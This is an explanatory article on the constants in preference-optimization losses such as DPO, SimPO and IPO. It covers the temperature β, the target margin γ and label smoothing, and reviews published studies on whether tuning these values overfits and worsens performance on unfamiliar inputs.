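# Preference loss hyperparameters and out-of-distribution generalization

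## What are the constants in a preference loss, and how can tuning them overfit?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training, after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Developers train the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one that a person or another model preferred (the chosen response) and one that lost (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one by minimizing a loss, a formula that assigns a number to each pair. The formula contains a few constants, or hyperparameters, which developers fix before training starts. They usually try several values and keep whichever scores best on data or benchmarks close to the training set. Those values may suit familiar inputs but worsen behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

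*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known preference loss (DPO), which is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models that used DPO or a close relative, though he thinks most labs now have the resources for methods that can achieve better results.

### From comparisons to a loss

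The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

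In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to earn high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point. That copy is the reference model, π₀. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the model π′ that best balances reward against penalty has a closed form,

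π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[ π′(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it vanishes when one subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of π′ then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

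DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, a score for a response computed from the model's own log-probabilities, without a separate reward model. Their difference is the reward gap.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went a step further and dropped the reference model too. Part of their motive was memory, and part was a mismatch they had measured: among training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward, it gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token in almost half. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Since text generation follows the model's log-probabilities and makes no use of a reference model, they made the average itself the reward:

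SimPO loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the target margin, a constant that the reward gap must exceed for the preferred response to be assigned a probability above 1/2 of being the better of the pair.

### The constants and their usual values

Both losses contain β, which the documentation of PyTorch's *DPOLoss* calls a temperature. It is unrelated to the sampling temperature that controls how random a chatbot's output is. In DPO, β multiplies the log-probability differences in the loss and, by the derivation above, sets how strongly the optimum stays tied to the reference model. SimPO has no reference model, so its β only multiplies the log-probability differences.

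Label smoothing, the third constant, is optional and applies to either loss. It trains the model as if a fixed share ε of the labels were wrong. In conservative DPO, the smoothed loss is −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u), where u is the reward gap. This loss is lowest at u = log[(1 − ε)/ε], or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, whereas the unsmoothed loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In Hugging Face's widely used training library, ε defaults to 0 and β to 0.1, according to the *DPO Trainer* documentation. The library also offers a "robust" variant, which uses ε as an estimate of the share of flipped labels and corrects the loss for it. The documentation lists 0.1 as a typical value of ε for this variant.

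Searches over β and γ are mostly small. Rafailov and colleagues swept β on a controlled task, writing positive film reviews, but did not meaningfully tune it for summarization. Meng and colleagues searched grids for SimPO and for every method they compared it with. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues studied the grid itself. They also added a length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by response length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a side experiment with four SimPO settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, holds β fixed and sweeps only the learning rate and the amount of data.

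| Loss | Source | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | none |
| DPO | Meng and colleagues | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | none |
| DPO | Ahrabian and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.5 | none |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 2.0, 2.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| SimPO | Ahrabian and colleagues | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| SimPO | *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 2 to 10 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | Ahrabian and colleagues | 1.0 to 3.5 | none |
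| Length-normalized DPO | *Olmo 3* | 5 (fixed) | none |

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 for SimPO. Two of their four final settings fall outside these ranges, with γ at 0.3 for one model and 1.6 for another.

Values of β in DPO and SimPO aren't directly comparable, because DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and SimPO averages them. If two responses have 200 tokens each and the chosen one leads by a small amount d per token, DPO with β = 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.1 × 200 × d, or 20d. SimPO with β = 2 gives a gap of 2d, so DPO's gap is ten times larger even though its β is twenty times smaller. The two gaps would be equal only for responses of 20 tokens, and even then d would be a lead over the reference model in DPO and a raw lead in SimPO. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but uses values of β similar to SimPO's, which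 confirms that dividing by length accounts for most of the difference in scale.

Reusing a value from one loss in the other can work badly. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO collapsed when trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with a β of 0.1, a typical value for DPO, and used a β of 2.5 and one epoch instead. Because both settings changed, β may not have been the only cause of the collapse.

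The units of γ also vary. In the loss above, γ is subtracted after multiplying by β. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, write the same term as βγ, so their γ is a lead in log-probability per token. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports the ratio γ/β as 0.3 at β = 10, which makes γ equal to 3 in Meng and colleagues' notation. The ratio is easier to interpret because it is the target lead per token. Meng and colleagues' setting of β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6 gives a target lead of 0.8, at which the chosen response's typical token is about 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. Their setting of β = 2.5 and γ = 0.3 gives a target lead of 0.12, or a factor of only 1.13.

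### Three things called "margin"

The word "margin" often causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. It can mean γ, the target margin, which a developer sets before training and which stays fixed, or the reward gap, which is computed for each pair and changes at every training step. Hugging Face's library logs the average reward gap as "rewards/margins", and Meng and colleagues call the gap the "reward margin" and γ the "target reward margin". A report that "the margin increased during training" therefore refers to the reward gap and implies nothing about γ.

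A third use refers to a property of the data, which is how much better the chosen response really is. A pair might contain a correct proof and a wrong one, or a good summary and one nearly as good, but the label "chosen" is the same in both cases. Offset DPO, a variant that Lambert describes, requires a wider reward gap when the preference is stronger.

Some quantities fit more than one category. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, treat the reward gap as a property of the dataset and argue that γ should match it, but they compute it from the starting model's log-probabilities, so it also depends on the model. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that length-normalized DPO behaves like SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, because the reference model's own gap between the two responses takes the place of γ in the formula.

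### Two kinds of overfitting

Training can fit its pairs too closely. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, and the unsmoothed DPO loss treats that verdict as certain. The loss always falls a little further if the reward gap widens, even where a second labeller would have disagreed, and in the limit no positive β holds the model near its reference. When a model overfits this way, its training loss keeps improving while reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher) stalls or drops on held-out pairs from the same source. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes DPO's weak results on unfamiliar prompts to this overfitting, but it compares DPO with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish whether one β overfits more than another.

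Searching for the best setting can also overfit, even if no single training run does. Meng and colleagues' SimPO grid has two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates, so a full search covers 48 combinations. AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which they report results, has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all 48 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would still be about 4 points above the true rate. In practice, every setting is tested on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated, which reduces this inflation but does not eliminate it. The inflation also favours methods with more constants. Ahrabian and colleagues' grid, for example, gives SimPO 24 combinations of β and γ but DPO only five values of β.

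Few papers correct for how they chose their hyperparameters. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is unusual in stating that its confidence intervals "do not adjust for configuration selection". Its sensitivity tests use 224 prompts and a single random seed.

Testing on fresh prompts from the training source would reveal both kinds of overfitting, because memorized pairs don't help with new ones and a setting that did well by chance loses its advantage on a new sample. The tradeoff discussed here is harder to detect because the setting really does perform better on fresh data from the training source, but worse on data from elsewhere.

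### What counts as "elsewhere"

Data are in-distribution when their prompts, responses and labels come from the same source as the training data. Each of the three can shift.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a shift in prompts by giving news articles to a model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Its win rate against the datasets' reference summaries was about 61% on Reddit and 36% on news. Some of that drop may be because the news articles had stronger reference summaries.

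Responses shift when the pairs in the data come from models other than the one being trained. Meng and colleagues tried to reduce this shift in half of their set-ups. They kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, sampled five new responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and used a separate scoring model to pick the best and worst.

Labels change with the judging criteria, even when the texts stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries with those of a reinforcement learning baseline. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when they asked only which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of comparisons.

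In practice the shifts occur together. Ahrabian and colleagues train on one safety dataset, test on prompts from another, and grade the responses with a reward model that was not used to label the training pairs.

### The claim under test

The claim that tuning the constants can overfit means that some setting a scores higher than another setting b in-distribution but lower out-of-distribution, when both runs use the same starting model, pairs, learning rate and number of steps. For example, a might win 60% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 40% on shifted ones, while b wins 57% and 45%. If b instead won 57% and 38%, a would be the better setting, even though its win rate fell from 60% to 40%. Nearly every model does worse on unfamiliar inputs, so a drop by itself is no evidence about the constants.

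Showing a flip takes four scores, from two settings on two test sets. Neither test set can have been used to choose the settings. Each difference has to exceed both the sampling noise of its test set and the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which rules out many published sweeps. The metric also has to be the same on both test sets. Meng and colleagues found that reward accuracy kept rising with γ after the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had begun to fall, but this doesn't establish a flip, because the metric changed along with the prompts. Reward accuracy measures how a model ranks responses written in advance, while the win rate measures how often a judge prefers the responses the model writes itself.

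Experiments that score the same settings on both familiar and shifted inputs give direct evidence of whether tuning trades performance on one for the other. A sweep of β on a single benchmark, or a shift test with β fixed, gives only indirect evidence. It can make a trade-off more or less plausible, but it can't show that the ranking of settings reverses between familiar and shifted inputs.

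## What does a target margin do, and when does a larger one stop helping?

The target margin comes from classification theory. A classifier that separates two classes by a wide margin often makes fewer mistakes on new examples than one that barely separates them. Meng and colleagues cite this result as a reason for adding the target margin γ to SimPO, where the two "classes" are the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. They add that the benefit is typical of models trained from random initial weights. Preference optimization starts from a model that already writes well, so training can also make its writing worse.

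### How γ changes the gradient

Let m be the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token:

m = log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|

SimPO's reward gap is then βm, and its loss for one pair is −log σ(βm − γ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the chain rule gives

d(loss)/dm = −β · σ(γ − βm)

The minus sign means that gradient descent always raises m, and β·σ(γ − βm) is the size of the gradient. It is close to β when m is far below the target lead γ/β, equals β/2 when m reaches γ/β, and shrinks towards zero as m increases further.

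When β = 2 and the model already ranks a pair correctly with a lead of m = 0.5, the push at γ = 0 is 2σ(−1), or about 0.54. At γ = 1 it is 2σ(0) = 1.0, the same push a tied pair would get at γ = 0. At γ = 3 it is 2σ(2), or about 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. Half of the maximum push remains when the lead reaches γ/β, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which is about models that state falsehoods confidently, derives the same gradient and describes the push as lasting until that point.

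These raw sizes exaggerate the effect on training. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same number changes little, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RePO*. The more important effect of γ is on how much weight each pair gets relative to the others. With β = 2 again, a misranked pair at m = −0.5 gets 2.7 times as much weight as the pair above when γ = 0, 1.8 times when γ = 1, and only 1.1 times when γ = 3. A large margin therefore weights pairs almost equally, including those the model already ranks correctly.

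The loss that Wu and colleagues propose is the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity with γ/β fixed. In this limit, only pairs below the target margin affect the gradient, and they all get equal weight. In one of their runs, the share of pairs above the target rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. The model did as well as any they trained, even though it was learning from only about half of its data.

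### The cost in calibration

Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and write u for the reward gap in A's favour. Nine labels in ten make A the chosen response and contribute −log σ(u − γ) to the loss. The tenth reverses the pair and contributes −log σ(−u − γ). The average loss is

−0.9 · log σ(u − γ) − 0.1 · log σ(−u − γ)

With γ = 0, this loss is lowest when the gap u is log 9, or about 2.20, which matches the annotators' actual preference rate because σ(2.20) = 0.90. With γ = 1, the best gap is about 3.10, which corresponds to 96% confidence. With γ = 3, it is about 5.08, or 99.4%. The margin overstates confidence more when annotators are more evenly split. A 60% preference becomes 68% with γ = 1 and 91% with γ = 3.

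The distortion arises because SimPO subtracts γ from the gap of whichever response won. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a term "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models, but in sport the home team is known before the match. In SimPO, the term depends on the result, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to less than one, and the model has to widen the gap to compensate.

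This calculation assumes that the model can't memorize the label of each pair, so similar pairs with opposite labels have to share one gap. The overconfidence matters even though the model doesn't use σ(u) to generate text, because the gap is computed from the log-probabilities that it does use, and widening the gap changes them.

### SimPO's margin study

Meng and colleagues examined these changes by training with a range of γ values. Their ablations mostly use Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on example conversations before training it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. As γ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose and then fell. The reward gaps also became more spread out, and the average log-probability of the chosen responses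 dropped. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards accurately and keeping the model's likelihoods well calibrated, but left it for future work.

Training can make chosen responses less likely because the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Suppose the average log-probability per token falls from −1.0 to −1.5 for the chosen response and from −1.2 to −2.5 for the rejected one. The lead m grows from 0.2 to 1.0, but the typical probability of a token in the chosen response falls from 37% to 22%. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may appear in no training pair and may be worse than both.

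*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes a simplified case in which such a drop must occur. Two responses differ in one token and then continue identically. If the model already assigns the shared continuation a higher probability after the right token than after the wrong one, a training step that widens the gap between the two responses makes that continuation less likely in the chosen response. Such pairs are common in mathematics, where changing one digit makes a correct answer wrong.

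Removing the margin (setting γ to 0) also hurt performance, at least for Mistral-Base, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 16.8%. The win rate fell only from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral-Instruct, an existing chat model that Meng and colleagues trained on pairs of its own responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical queries, Mistral-Base fell from 16.6% to 11.7% and Mistral-Instruct from 21.0% to 20.5%.

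The tuned target lead γ/β was 0.8 for Mistral-Base but only 0.12 for Mistral-Instruct, so the ablation removed much less margin from Mistral-Instruct. The win rates have standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the 1.2-point drop on Mistral-Instruct is indistinguishable from noise. The 4.7-point drop on Mistral-Base is much less likely to be noise, but it may overstate the value of the margin if β and the learning rate stayed at values tuned for γ = 1.6.

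### Did the margin damage other abilities?

Meng and colleagues also tested their models on six academic benchmarks, though only at the γ they had chosen for each model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by less than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose by 2 to 14 points. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell for all four models:

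| Starting model | Target lead γ/β | Learning rate | GSM8K before | After SimPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 0.80 | 3e-7 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.12 | 5e-7 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.50 | 6e-7 | 46.3 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.56 | 1e-6 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 49.8 |

Mistral-Base had the largest margin but lost only 6 points, while Llama-3-Instruct lost 18, which suggests that a large margin wasn't the main cause. DPO, which has no γ, lowered both models' scores by about as much. The losses correlate better with SimPO's learning rates, but four models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish the cause.

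A later experiment strengthens the case for the learning rate. After users complained about lost abilities, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. Raising the rate from 5e-7 to 1e-6 lifted the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 44.6% to 53.7%, but cut the score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, from 77.0% to 57.4%. (This experiment used a different GSM8K set-up from the table's, and the starting model scored 78.5%.) This trade-off depends on the model. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the rate from 6e-7 to 1e-6 changed both scores by about a point.

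### Is the fall in win rate a failure to generalize?

SimPO's margin study can't settle this because it changed both the prompts and the metric. As the example of falling probabilities shows, a model can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them, even on the same prompts.

A cleaner test would measure the win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts for every value of γ. If this win rate peaked at the same γ as the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the shift in prompts would not explain why larger margins lower the AlpacaEval 2 score. If it kept rising while the AlpacaEval 2 score fell, the larger margin would be improving responses to familiar prompts but worsening responses to unfamiliar ones.

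Some evidence suggests that large margins can do harm even without distribution shift. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts with SimPO. At a learning rate of 1e-6, every margin from 0 to 2 led to over-optimization, in which the training objective improves while the output gets worse, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2e-7, training was stable and a suitable margin helped. The evidence at the higher rate is mainly extreme drops in likelihood during training, and each setting was run only once.

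Ranking accuracy and response quality can also diverge when the margin varies. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that one of its variants ranked in-domain pairs better but generated worse responses. This conflict would matter less for a separate reward model, which is used only for ranking.

Other sweeps of a fixed margin have the same limitation, and their peaks are not always clear. Wu and colleagues tried target margins from 0 to 1. As the target increased, the average lead on training pairs kept growing, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to over-optimization, but they too measured ranking on one set of prompts and generation on another.

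Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, kept SimPO's loss but replaced its reward with a measure of how evenly a response spreads its information. They tried seven values of γ/β from 0.1 to 1.3. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 63.2% at 0.3, but it was still 62.4% at 0.9 and 59.6% at 1.3. Run-to-run error was about 2.5 points, so this curve is nearly flat. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rate fell from 34.3% at 0.1 to 21.9% at 0.7, recovered to 30.9% at 1.1, and dropped again to 26.4% at 1.3. Both models were trained on responses written by Llama, and learning from another model's text may have made Mistral more sensitive to γ. Mistral's curve is so erratic, however, that it is weak evidence for any particular optimum.

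### DPO's reference model as a margin

DPO has no γ, yet it has something that does a similar job. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let δ₀ be the same quantity under the reference model. The DPO loss rearranges to

DPO loss = −log σ( βδ − βδ₀ )

In length-normalized DPO, the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses takes the place of SimPO's fixed margin γ, so the margin differs from pair to pair. *AlphaDPO* (2024) describes SimPO as length-normalized DPO with a reference model that gives every token the same probability. Every response then has the same average log-probability under the reference, so the reference contributes no margin and SimPO has to add γ explicitly.

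A constant γ is positive for every pair, but βδ₀ is negative wherever the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be a problem. Suppose that β = 1 and δ₀ = −3, and that training raises δ to −1. The reward gap is now 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in the chosen response under the Bradley-Terry model. But the rejected response is still e (about 2.7) times as probable as the chosen one. The push has also shrunk from 0.5 to 0.12, so progress slows before the model ranks the pair correctly.

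Yang and colleagues estimate that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, even the ideal balance between reward and KL penalty would leave the rejected response more probable on 45.5% of pairs. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. Their average reward difference is 0.02, which corresponds to a preference of just 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. A more realistic difference of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference, would raise δ by 22. The share of affected pairs would then fall but remain substantial, because the reference model's gaps have a standard deviation of about 47.

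*Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post by Cho, replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a pair meets its margin. Training usually starts from the reference model itself, so every pair meets its margin at the outset and the model learns nothing. If the reference term has a larger weight than the model's own term, the model learns mainly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. With the logistic loss, every pair starts with a reward gap of zero and gets half of the maximum gradient weight, so ordinary DPO does learn from the start, although Cho suggests that it would learn very little at first.

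Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's constant margin γ can stand in for the reference model, because the batch average of δ₀ stayed within a narrow range when they trained Pythia-1B with DPO. However, a batch average hides differences between pairs, and these may be very large, given the standard deviation of 47 in the Llama experiment. Much of that spread may reflect length, because DPO sums log-probabilities over all of a response's tokens. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), replace the constant with a margin adjusted for each pair during training.

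If the reference model already supplies a margin, adding a constant margin should bring little benefit. When Meng and colleagues tried this with DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues instead add a margin that varies with the reference model's confidence:

γ · ( 1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x) )

This sum is larger when the reference model finds both responses unlikely. Here γ is a weight on the sum, so its values can't be compared directly with SimPO's. In a sweep of γ from 0.10 to 0.40 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 26% at 0.10 and 0.15, 32.6% at 0.20, and 34.0% at 0.25, then between 30.9% and 32.9% at higher values. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the jump at 0.20 is too large to be sampling noise alone. The peak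 at 0.25 could be noise, since the score at 0.40 is only 1.1 points lower. The sweep shows that too small a margin hurts this method, but it doesn't show how large the margin can get before it hurts too.

To test whether the extra margin compensates for a poor reference, Yang and colleagues made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. Trained on the remaining pairs, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% and their method reached 27.6%. In a separate test with the ordinary reference model, raising every negative δ₀ to zero gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the full method, so avoiding negative margins can't account for the whole result.

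The main comparison uses γ = 0.25, the best value in the sweep. At that setting, the method beats SimPO by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 lead is smaller than the 3-point spread among the method's own scores for γ from 0.20 to 0.40. The sweep used only AlpacaEval 2, so a different γ might have done better on Arena-Hard.

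## What does the temperature do, and does a looser setting overfit?

In DPO, β controls how far the ideal solution of the loss moves from the reference model, but real training runs follow this only partly. A large β should keep the model close, and a small β should let it move further to satisfy the preference labels. If β is too small, the model should fit quirks of its training pairs, and its performance should drop most on unfamiliar inputs.

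### How far the loss asks the model to move

Let Δ be the log-ratio gap, which is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. The reward gap is then βΔ, and the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ). If a share p of annotators prefers one response to the other, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p, which gives

Δ = log( p / (1 − p) ) / β

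For p = 0.9, the best gap is 22 at β = 0.1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5. A gap of 22 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.5 billion, compared with 81 for a gap of 4.4. DPO sums over all of a response's tokens, so small changes per token can produce even the larger factor. Over 200 tokens, a gap of 22 averages 0.11 per token, or a gain of about 12% for a typical token.

A dataset with one verdict per pair implies that every annotator agrees. In that case, the best gap is infinite at every β, and the loss pushes the model toward giving the rejected response zero probability. Azar and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They thought the older method, which uses a separate reward model, was less prone to this problem. A reward model usually underfits its data and gives even unanimous pairs a finite difference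 in reward, which the KL penalty can balance.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

IPO loss = ( Δ − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ replaces β. The loss sets a finite target of 1/(2τ) for the gap and pulls the gap back if training overshoots. When annotators disagree, the opposing labels partly cancel, and the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ).

| Share preferring the response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
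|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

In *GAW-PO*, IPO, which has a finite target, did no better than DPO. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, IPO with τ = 0.1 averaged 40.7 and DPO with β = 0.1 averaged 41.0, compared with 39.9 for the starting model. But this is a weak test of Azar and colleagues' argument, because each run lasted only one epoch and DPO had little time to approach its infinite target.

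### β also changes the size of each step

Since training always stops at some finite point, it matters how quickly the gap grows. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, examined the gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap:

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

Training starts from the reference model, where Δ = 0, so the initial push is β/2, and halving β halves it. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, this slows early training as much as halving the learning rate would. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

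A small β therefore asks for a larger move but pushes the model less strongly towards it. To find where training ends up, Kruzhilov assumes that it effectively stops once the push falls below some cutoff c, which stands for noise, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to c gives the gap at which training stops:

Δ = log( β/c − 1 ) / β, for β > 2c

If β is 2c or less, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the push starts at or below the cutoff and the model barely moves. Above 2c, the final gap rises to a peak near β = 4.6c and then falls. With c = 0.0006, for example, the formula gives a gap of about 460 at β = 0.00275, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

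Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with SGD on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The learning rate was the same for all 14 values of β, some of which appear below. The last column gives a loss on held-out pairs, computed from the model's own log-probabilities without multiplying by β, so the rows are comparable.

| β | KL from reference, per token | Mean log-ratio gap | Held-out pair loss |
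|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 13.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 10.4 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 9.9 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 9.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 11.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 13.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 13.8 |

The distance from the reference model rises and then falls, as the formula predicts. The average gaps are about a third of the predicted ones because the formula describes a single idealized pair. The matching shape is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Kruzhilov estimated c from the same sweep.

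Most developers would not see this peak, because Adam's rescaling of gradients cancels the factor of β. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a tiny constant in Adam's formula dominates the rescaling. Kruzhilov estimates that this happens at a β of around 10⁻⁶ for Qwen3-4B at the start of training, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Runs with Adam at a β of 10⁻⁶ or less did stay close to the reference model.

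Once Adam cancels the constant factor of β, the remaining weight on the gradient is σ(−βΔ). This weight starts at 1/2 for every β and shrinks as βΔ grows, so it stays large for longer when β is small. A smaller β therefore generally moves the model further from the reference model, if training runs long enough for the difference to show.

### Why loss values can't be compared across β

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A model with Δ = 100 trained at β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.313, as a model with Δ = 50 trained at β = 0.02, although the first has moved twice as far in log-ratio terms. The same model also gets different losses at different values of β. With Δ = 20, the loss is 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.13 at β = 0.1, even though the model ranks the pair identically.

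Kruzhilov found real runs that show this. Two Qwen3-4B models trained on UltraFeedback with SGD, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with twice the β and half the learning rate. The product of β and the learning rate was the same, and after six epochs the validation losses were almost equal:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL from reference, per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
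| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed, IFEval | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The model trained at β = 0.01 moved almost three times as far from its starting point as the other model, measured by KL divergence, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2's chat prompts was 14 points lower. The results are averages over four seeds, and the standard deviations of the win rates are about 2 points or less, so the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. A developer looking only at validation loss would have had no reason to prefer either model.

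Matching the product of β and the learning rate doesn't always produce equal losses. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, the validation losses of a matched pair differed by up to 0.03, and the training losses also remained different.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it equals zero at Δ = 0:

(1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

This loss has the same minimum as DPO's but a different scale. It equals −38 for the model with Δ = 100 and −19 for the one with Δ = 50, so it distinguishes models that DPO's loss doesn't. It also removes β from the initial gradient, which makes β and the learning rate easier to tune separately. However, it doesn't improve the trained model. With rescaled learning rates, the UltraFeedback runs reached win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, close to those of the original runs.

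### Why unfamiliar inputs might need a tighter setting

The closed-form solution behind DPO gives a reason to expect the best β to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In this ideal solution, a response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then normalized. If the learned reward r is 0.5 too high for some kind of response, the odds of that response against correctly scored ones are too high by a factor of e^(0.5/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.5, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.02.

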